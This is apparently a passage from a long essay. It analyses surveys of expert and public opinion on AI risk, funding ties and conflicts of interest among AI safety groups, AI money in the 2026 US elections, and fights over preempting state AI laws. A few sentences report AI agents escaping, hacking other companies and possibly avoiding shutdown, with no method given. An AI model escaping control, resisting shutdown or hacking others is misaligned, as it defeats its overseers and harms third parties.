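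Field suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Field also had respondents read a short passage, either a warning about technology or, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages clearly changed their opinions.

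Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from seven people, and most of the safety researchers had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey. Self-selection can greatly affect survey results on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the topic put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average before it began. AI researchers had averaged 16.2 percent on a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

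### Eight weeks of argument

If people doubt that AI is dangerous because they don't know the arguments, studying those arguments should make them more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes something close to a test of this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who feared that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it very unlikely. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the wider effective altruism movement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts.

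For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. Their median answers were as follows:

| | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
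| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics and the worried group agreed that "powerful AI" was coming, meaning a system that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed mainly about how long AI would take to far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

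The groups also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes. The skeptics generally distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behavior. If that was their standard, the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 should have raised their estimates at least a little.

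The result fits poorly with Field's explanation, since the skeptics spent far more time on the question than the worried group and hardly changed their views. The institute thinks the two sides understood each other, because each could summarize the other's arguments well. One commenter was less sure, because the skeptics' summary of the worried group's view left out the first point in that group's own account, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

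The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between their estimates can't show how many experts hold views in between. It does show that intelligent people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of more than 100.

### How expert estimates have moved

Large surveys give a better picture of opinion in the middle. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer to one version of the question about extinction or severe disempowerment was 5 percent. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

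The researchers didn't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least that chance. More than half of all respondents also thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, so fear of catastrophe and concern about injustice are compatible.

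*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts had belonged to two confident camps, nearly all of the variation would have come from disagreement.

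Experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while the public's estimate hardly changed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The expected score for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

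Superforecasters are no longer the group that doubts AI's capabilities, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. Their median year for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

The panel's risk estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The panel considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Someone who gave the fast scenario a 25 percent chance and the slow one 75 percent would put the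 overall risk at 4 percent.

It isn't clear that expert estimates of catastrophe have risen. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar and the institute describe, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 12 percent, and superforecasters at 2.13 percent. But that tournament had different participants, who were not asked to assume a particular speed of progress. The two groups' estimates for smaller disasters now look similar. In 2026 the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

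Support for a slowdown seems to have spread more clearly than belief in extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That alone doesn't make them safety advocates, because an ethicist, a humanist, or someone who expects AI to be safe but wants time to prepare for lost jobs could give the same answer.

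### What the public fears and what moves it

In two polls, most Americans surveyed saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity and 63 percent thought people would probably lose control of it. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The questions differed, so the two results don't establish a trend.

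These answers are hard to take as forecasts. The median member of the public on the institute's panel gave only a 35 percent chance to the event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Human extinction by then would count as such an event, so it can't be more likely. Some people may expect extinction after 2050, but many respondents are probably expressing unease when they tell a pollster that it is likely. In the YouGov poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots also found them at least somewhat helpful.

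When the institute asked about everyday effects over the next 20 years, the public was gloomier than the experts about most of them:

| Expectation for the United States | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

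The last row comes closest in these surveys to measuring the humanists' concern, and experts share that concern as much as the public does. But most experts (58.3 percent) expect AI to make people better at making difficult decisions, while 39 percent of the public expects it to make people worse and 36.9 percent expects it to make them better.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which concerns would make people act. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public about AI's risks. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 groups of four messages drawn at random and picked the most and least persuasive in each group.

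Overall, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. However, people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and messages about weapons worked mainly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

So a fear can be widespread without being the one most likely to move people. That fits the distraction experiments, in which headlines about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without consistently reducing other worries. But the message test used forced choices, which rank messages against each other, so a message in last place might still persuade many people, and nobody checked whether respondents went on to sign a petition. Wording also affected the results, and one badly received line about an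 AI therapist lowered them for the whole mental health theme. The test also came before the incidents and resignations of 2026, which may have made loss of control feel less abstract.

### Twenty segments in five countries

The foundation had also surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents answered 15 questions by placing themselves between two opposed statements. The analysts combined related questions into a smaller set of scales, then used a statistical model that treats the population as a mixture of overlapping groups. They settled on 20 segments.

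Two of these groups don't fit neatly into the familiar camps. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly and are more willing than average to trust it with their finances or with mentoring their children. But they are very worried about their jobs, and twice as likely as others to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians" are older, richer and more progressive, and feel fairly secure in their jobs. They worry about AI in warfare, politics and human relationships, and 60 percent of them think there isn't enough regulation.

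The 20 segments are useful descriptions of combinations of opinion, but they don't prove that the public contains either 20 or six distinct kinds of people. A mixture model can divide a continuous spread of opinion into groups even if there are no gaps between them, and a larger sample often supports more groups. The analysts also designed the 15 questions to be polarizing.

Comparisons between countries are even rougher. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a European survey in which more than 60 percent of respondents viewed AI and robots at work positively, and an American one in which 71 percent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. They note that European workers generally have stronger legal protection. But the two surveys asked different questions, and only 31 percent of respondents in the foundation's own survey, which covered four European countries and one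 other, were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Morris (2026) writes in *VET* that attitudes in China and parts of the Global South are quite different from American ones. Conclusions from these surveys therefore apply mainly to rich Western democracies.

### Groups, overlaps and scales

Morris describes opinions about AI by how good or bad people think it is, how well they think it works and how fast they expect it to change things. Scales like these fit the survey evidence better than a list of camps does. Safety advocates and impact skeptics, for example, look like opposite ends of the speed scale. The worried and skeptical groups in the adversarial collaboration expected much the same technology, but their estimates of when it would displace humanity differed by about 400 years.

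Capability skeptics are harder to classify. Only 27 percent of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, so this doubt was common among experts before the breakthroughs of 2026. Field did not find it among the most strongly connected beliefs, and a person can doubt today's methods while fearing their successors. By spring 2026 the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. That forecast is compatible with doubting that AGI will come soon, but hard to reconcile with a large group of experts thinking it will never come.

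Builders and safety advocates expect some of the same things from AI but would respond differently. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* saw a 10 percent risk of catastrophe under rapid progress and also forecast a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Field asked people when they wanted AGI, which separates those who would hurry from those who would wait. But people could want to hurry because they think delay does harm, because they are confident AI can be switched off, or because they fear China.

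Many people share the concerns of humanists and ethicists, but these surveys don't identify either as a separate group. A parent who worries about chatbots may be satisfied once they are safe for children, but a humanist would still object to handing human relationships over to them. Many AI researchers worry about inequality without wanting to prioritize it over catastrophe. The co-authorship study also found that about half of the more active researchers had published on both safety and ethics.

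None of these surveys measured geopolitical realism. Fear of weapons among Trump voters is the closest evidence, but someone can fear a weapon without caring which country leads in AI. Pollsters could usefully ask whether people would accept a slower and safer American AI industry if China moved ahead as a result.

None of these studies directly measured which concern people treat as decisive. Researchers could do this by asking people which policy they favor, then asking again after telling them to suppose that one danger had disappeared. The adversarial collaboration came close, but its participants estimated how much particular discoveries would change their views on the probability of catastrophe, not on what governments should do.

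## Funding, employment and the charge of self-interest

Asking people which concern they treat as decisive works only if they answer honestly, and each camp suspects the others of hiding self-interested motives. Critics say that builders want profit, geopolitical realists want military contracts, ethicists and skeptics want attention, and humanists want to protect established trades from cheaper competition.

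Critics accuse safety advocates of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it can keep new competitors out. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, October 14, 2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*) and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Sacks had left his post by August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that he had repeated the charge.

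### What each camp stands to gain

The builders' financial interest is the easiest to quantify. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion, according to *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*, a Forbes article reposted by QOSHE. A law that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent would cost him about $300 million, so he would have a financial reason to spend millions to stop it even if he had no opinion about AI's dangers.

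Some realists also have money at stake. Alexandr Wang was running a company with military contracts when he helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, and his co-author Eric Schmidt was an early investor in Anthropic. After publishing his essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that profits if AI advances as he predicted. The fund gives him a reason to promote the forecast, but it also suggests he believes it.

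The desire for attention is a weaker explanation of what skeptics and ethicists think. Emily Bender has sold a book about AI hype, as have Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have sold one about extinction. Authors on every side want readers, so this desire can't explain which side they take. Yann LeCun has a more specific interest, because his new company is building an alternative to the language models he criticizes.

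Among humanists, the charge of self-interest fits Hollywood's screenwriters fairly well. In 2023 they went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from using AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. They were protecting their incomes, as unions are supposed to do. The charge fits the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum badly, since he wanted to keep his own field out of courtrooms and clinics.

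### Coefficient Giving and its ties to Anthropic

Safety advocates now have far more money behind them than their image as outsiders suggests. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field. The foundation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. By comparison, Timnit Gebru's research institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations.

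Critics suspect that this money serves Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organization when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. He joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety policy (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune supplied most of the foundation's money, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. If so, they can't keep any gains on those shares, but the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

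Future donations could tie safety research much more closely to Anthropic, whose seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At Forbes's estimate of $16.6 billion each, that would be about $93 billion, or 13 times the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has distributed so far. The pledges aren't legally binding, and nobody knows where the money would go. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

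Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is weak evidence of that motive, because a foundation that merely thought her protests ineffective would also have refused. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, but it still published her accusation.

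A better-documented problem is the funding of organizations that check the companies' work. Anthropic wants outside reviewers with no financial interest in it, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to such groups. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from large laboratories. Redwood Research, one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked other companies in July, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

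The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares fell sharply, money for examining AI companies would shrink just when those companies had more reason to cut corners. Donors could reduce this risk by selling their shares before any fall and setting the money aside. Selling would not stop the funding from narrowing the range of opinion, since a few wealthy people who think alike would still choose which researchers to support.

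### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also spent heavily on the congressional elections, largely through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which supports light regulation, started in August 2025, and NOTUS reports that it and its affiliates raised $125 million by the end of that year. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each and that Brockman and his wife were also among the largest donors.

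Public First, the main opposing network, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Election law does not require the nonprofit to name its donors, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found in April that it had disclosed only Anthropic as a donor. The company has since doubled its gift to $40 million. Anthropic (2026) says the nonprofit can't use the money to influence elections, but a group that can pay for public education with Anthropic's money has more of its other donors' money left for campaigns.

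In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on a single race in New York, where they fought over Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. The table combines figures from Stan and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending | Result |
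|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores; about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) in AI money for Darline Graham, mainly from Leading the Future's network | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
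| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, against her in November | Buckhout lost |

Neither network achieved much with its spending. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one. Leading the Future gained little from his defeat because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

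The November losses are harder to interpret. Graham, Marques and Buckhout were all Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so they might have lost without any AI money in their races. Sledge also found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Much of the rest of Leading the Future's spending that autumn went to safe seats, where it was unlikely to change the result but might win a future legislator's gratitude.

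Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, more than the $22 million spent by groups on the industry's side.

### How far to trust an interested witness

A motive doesn't make an argument false. Bostrom's formula for the best time to launch superintelligence gives the same answer whether a philosopher or an OpenAI shareholder works it out, and a reader who dislikes the answer has to find a fault in the assumptions. Motives matter more for testimony, where people believe a claim partly because of who makes it. The odds that a claim is true, after someone has made it, are

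prior odds × P(they say it if it is true) / P(they say it if it is false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell. The company that built it would warn of the danger 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, but also 60 percent of the time if the model were harmless, because frightening claims bring publicity. The company's warning should therefore raise the listener's estimate only to 27 percent. The same warning from an outside examiner who was equally likely to report a real danger, but gave false alarms only 10 percent of the time, should raise it to 69 percent. The company's interest makes its warning much less informative, but it gives no reason to think the model is safe.

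When people can check a claim, they don't need to judge the honesty of whoever makes it. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI super PACs copied, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. It benefits from this reputation because legislators are more likely to cooperate with a group they fear. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses a slightly different count and reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to supporting losing candidates. White has a motive too, selling subscriptions to a newsletter that criticizes the industry, but neither motive needs to be weighed here because anyone can compare the spending records with the results.

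Nobody can check Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk of extinction is above 10 percent. As Anthropic's head of alignment science, he knows more than most people about the company's models but also has a professional interest in its success. It isn't clear whether that interest would lead him to overstate or understate the risk, since a warning of extinction might advertise how powerful the models are, or it might frighten customers and invite a ban. His admission that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is harder to explain as advertising, because it concerns a failure in his own department. It therefore deserves more trust than the percentage, though it isn't evidence of how likely the failure is to kill anyone.

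### Sacrificed shares and requests for regulation

Self-interest is a poor explanation for views that people give up or risk money to express. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic in 2026, a year in which the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in a later funding round.

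A cynic's explanation, that a famous whistleblower gains an audience and perhaps a book contract, seems weak because few books earn as much as shares in a company growing that fast. A more reasonable objection is that money means less to someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years. That makes the sacrifice smaller than it looks, but only because the person believes the warning. None of this shows that the warning is correct, since people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

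Builders seldom get the chance to prove their sincerity through sacrifice. A venture capitalist who expects AI to cure cancer and one who only wants to get rich would buy the same shares and support the same candidates, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of a sacrifice as evidence of bad faith.

Anthropic's requests for regulation are the hardest to interpret. In July 2026 it asked for independent tests of the most advanced models, civil penalties, and a government power to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Sacks's theory explains part of this, because large companies can afford testing and lawyers more easily than small ones. In the same announcement, Anthropic also asked the government to tighten controls on chip exports and to curb "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Both measures would hold back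 Anthropic's competitors.

But Anthropic's most important competitors are OpenAI and Google, which can pay for lawyers too. The main duties in the California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they spare the startups that Sacks says the company wants to harm. The Commerce Department had restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models a month earlier, so the company may have concluded that a clear law would be better for business than sudden orders.

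The two companies' leaders also took opposite sides in the elections, although the companies sell similar products. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, while Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's network. If profit alone determined the companies' policies, their leaders should have agreed, unless Anthropic earns more from a reputation for caution than OpenAI would.

A company can also want regulation for a selfish reason that benefits everyone. A laboratory that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals could ask for rules that bind them all. The economist Bruce Yandle described a less attractive kind of self-interest in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their competitors for the day. Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023, casting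 company executives as the bootleggers.

Anthropic's profits don't show whether licensing would prevent a disaster, just as the bootleggers' profits don't show whether the laws reduced drinking. The company's profits are still a reason to read the details of any rule it proposes. The charge of regulatory capture would become much more convincing if the company supported blocking a rival's model but fought an equally well-founded order against its own.

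## Three political disputes and the alliances they produced

Legislators have to vote for or against a bill whatever their reasons, so people with very different concerns about AI can end up on the same side. People who share a concern can also end up opposing each other. Both happened in American disputes over state AI laws and chip sales to China, and in the international argument over whether anyone should build superintelligence.

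### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption is a national law or order that stops US states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Congress has passed very few laws on AI, so most AI laws have come from the states. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. AI companies complain that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups.

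Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bills ban on state*. The next year, Republicans put a ten-year version into President Trump's budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would let companies build technology for the military without interference from "anti-innovation politicians".

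Most of the opposition began only after the House had passed the bill. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats in the Senate, so removing the moratorium required four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as three Republicans who rebelled. Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass the moratorium, offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise that would shorten it to five years and add some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed striking the whole provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025.

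That margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. Cruz and the other supporters saw that they had lost, and all except Thom Tillis voted with the majority. A vote a day earlier might have been very close.

### How Bannon, Hawley, Warren and Sanders came to agree

In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), Hawley said Republicans should stand with working people and children. He also accused conservatives who backed the moratorium of betraying federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. But states' rights don't seem to be his decisive concern, because several of his own bills would impose national rules on AI companies. The Trichordist's *Senator Josh @HawleyMO Throws Down on Big Tech’s Copyright Theft* reproduces a speech in which he defended the states' freedom to act "while Congress gets its act together". A strong national law protecting children and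 workers would probably satisfy him.

Elizabeth Warren relies on the states for much the same reason. In a letter to fellow Democrats, Markey and Warren (2025) pointed out that Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate technology. They wanted states to remain free to protect children, prevent algorithmic discrimination, slow the rise in electricity prices and shield workers from dangerous workplace technology. Ethicists would share most of these aims.

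Bannon objects to the power of technology companies and to what they are trying to build. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that creating something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks the central issue on the religious right is "man's place in the cosmos". This is a humanist's objection with a theological basis, and it would apply even to a safe, unbiased AI.

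Bernie Sanders worries mainly about jobs and who gets the money. When a reporter asked about his alliance with Bannon, he said many people on the right "have the same concerns that I have". The Jerusalem Post (2026) lists the shared concerns as job loss, surveillance, distrust of large technology companies, and the power and water that data centers use. So the two men agree about more than a single vote, though they would still disagree about an automated economy that paid everyone well.

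The four did not need to settle such differences to defeat the moratorium, because without it each state would stay free to regulate. Texas could protect children from chatbots and Colorado could ban algorithmic discrimination without either having to support the other's law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the moratorium because it would have undone a child protection law her legislature had just passed, while Democrats could oppose it to save laws she might have voted against.

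Agreeing on a national policy is much harder. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal ban on building new data centers, and Bannon publicly supported it. By the summer of 2026 the Senate bill had no co-sponsors, so neither Hawley nor Warren had signed on, and the House version had the support of only 14 Democrats.

Supporters and opponents of the moratorium both wanted to beat China, so that concern didn't determine their positions either. The chairman of Students for Trump said the moratorium would stop California and New York from "handing our future to Communist China". Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the moratorium, said that all conservatives want to beat China but "have different prescriptions for doing so". Seventeen Republican governors endorsed Trump's aim of American dominance in AI while asking Congress to remove the moratorium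 provision.

### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act

In November 2025, the moratorium's supporters tried again, seeking to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. By December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

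Nine days later Trump acted without Congress. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. His main reason was that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race with foreign adversaries. He also objected that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

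Trump promised that the national law he wanted would not override state rules on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. Those exemptions covered much of what Republican opponents cared about, but they applied only to the future law, not to the lawsuits. Bannon was not persuaded, and Justen records that he called the order "entirely unenforceable".

He had a point, because a president can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made the legal version of this argument at each step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the federal government could still pressure states, and MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. Axios' *Justice Department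 joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado in April 2026. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to give people notice. The state had already postponed the original law once, so it might have weakened the law even without the lawsuit.

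Other states went further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois law, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

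These laws are still fairly mild. California lets companies write their own safety standards, provided they follow and are open about them. In February 2026 Holly Elmore of PauseAI accused OpenAI of breaking even that rule by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework called for. "I think they're just testing the law," she told Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026).

In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft national law that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats and 98 Republicans) asked Congress to remove the override, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The choice was harder for some safety advocates, such as Bullock,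 who in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

Obernolte and Trahan responded in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The largest developers would have to hire independent, government-licensed examiners and give them continuing access to company records. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. States would lose the power to impose new duties on AI developers in only three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

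That change could break up the alliance of 2025. The bill targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which matter most to safety advocates, and leaves states free to protect children and to regulate companies that use AI. Ethicists and populists would lose much less under it than under the moratorium. Safety advocates would give up three state laws but gain a federal power to stop a model, which none of those laws provides.

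Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on how the bill defines sufficient risk reduction. Examiners would judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for an AI model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Builders ask for this comparison, and Nick Bostrom's models show that it can justify very large risks. Safety advocates should therefore want the bill to limit risk regardless of the benefits.

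In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws stricter than the national one. Suppose Congress required companies to report incidents within seven days. Ordinary preemption would replace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline with that rule, while floor preemption would let New York keep its own. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter when a state demands faster reports but fewer audits. Builders would also lose most of what they wanted, because a company operating nationally would have to satisfy the strictest state.

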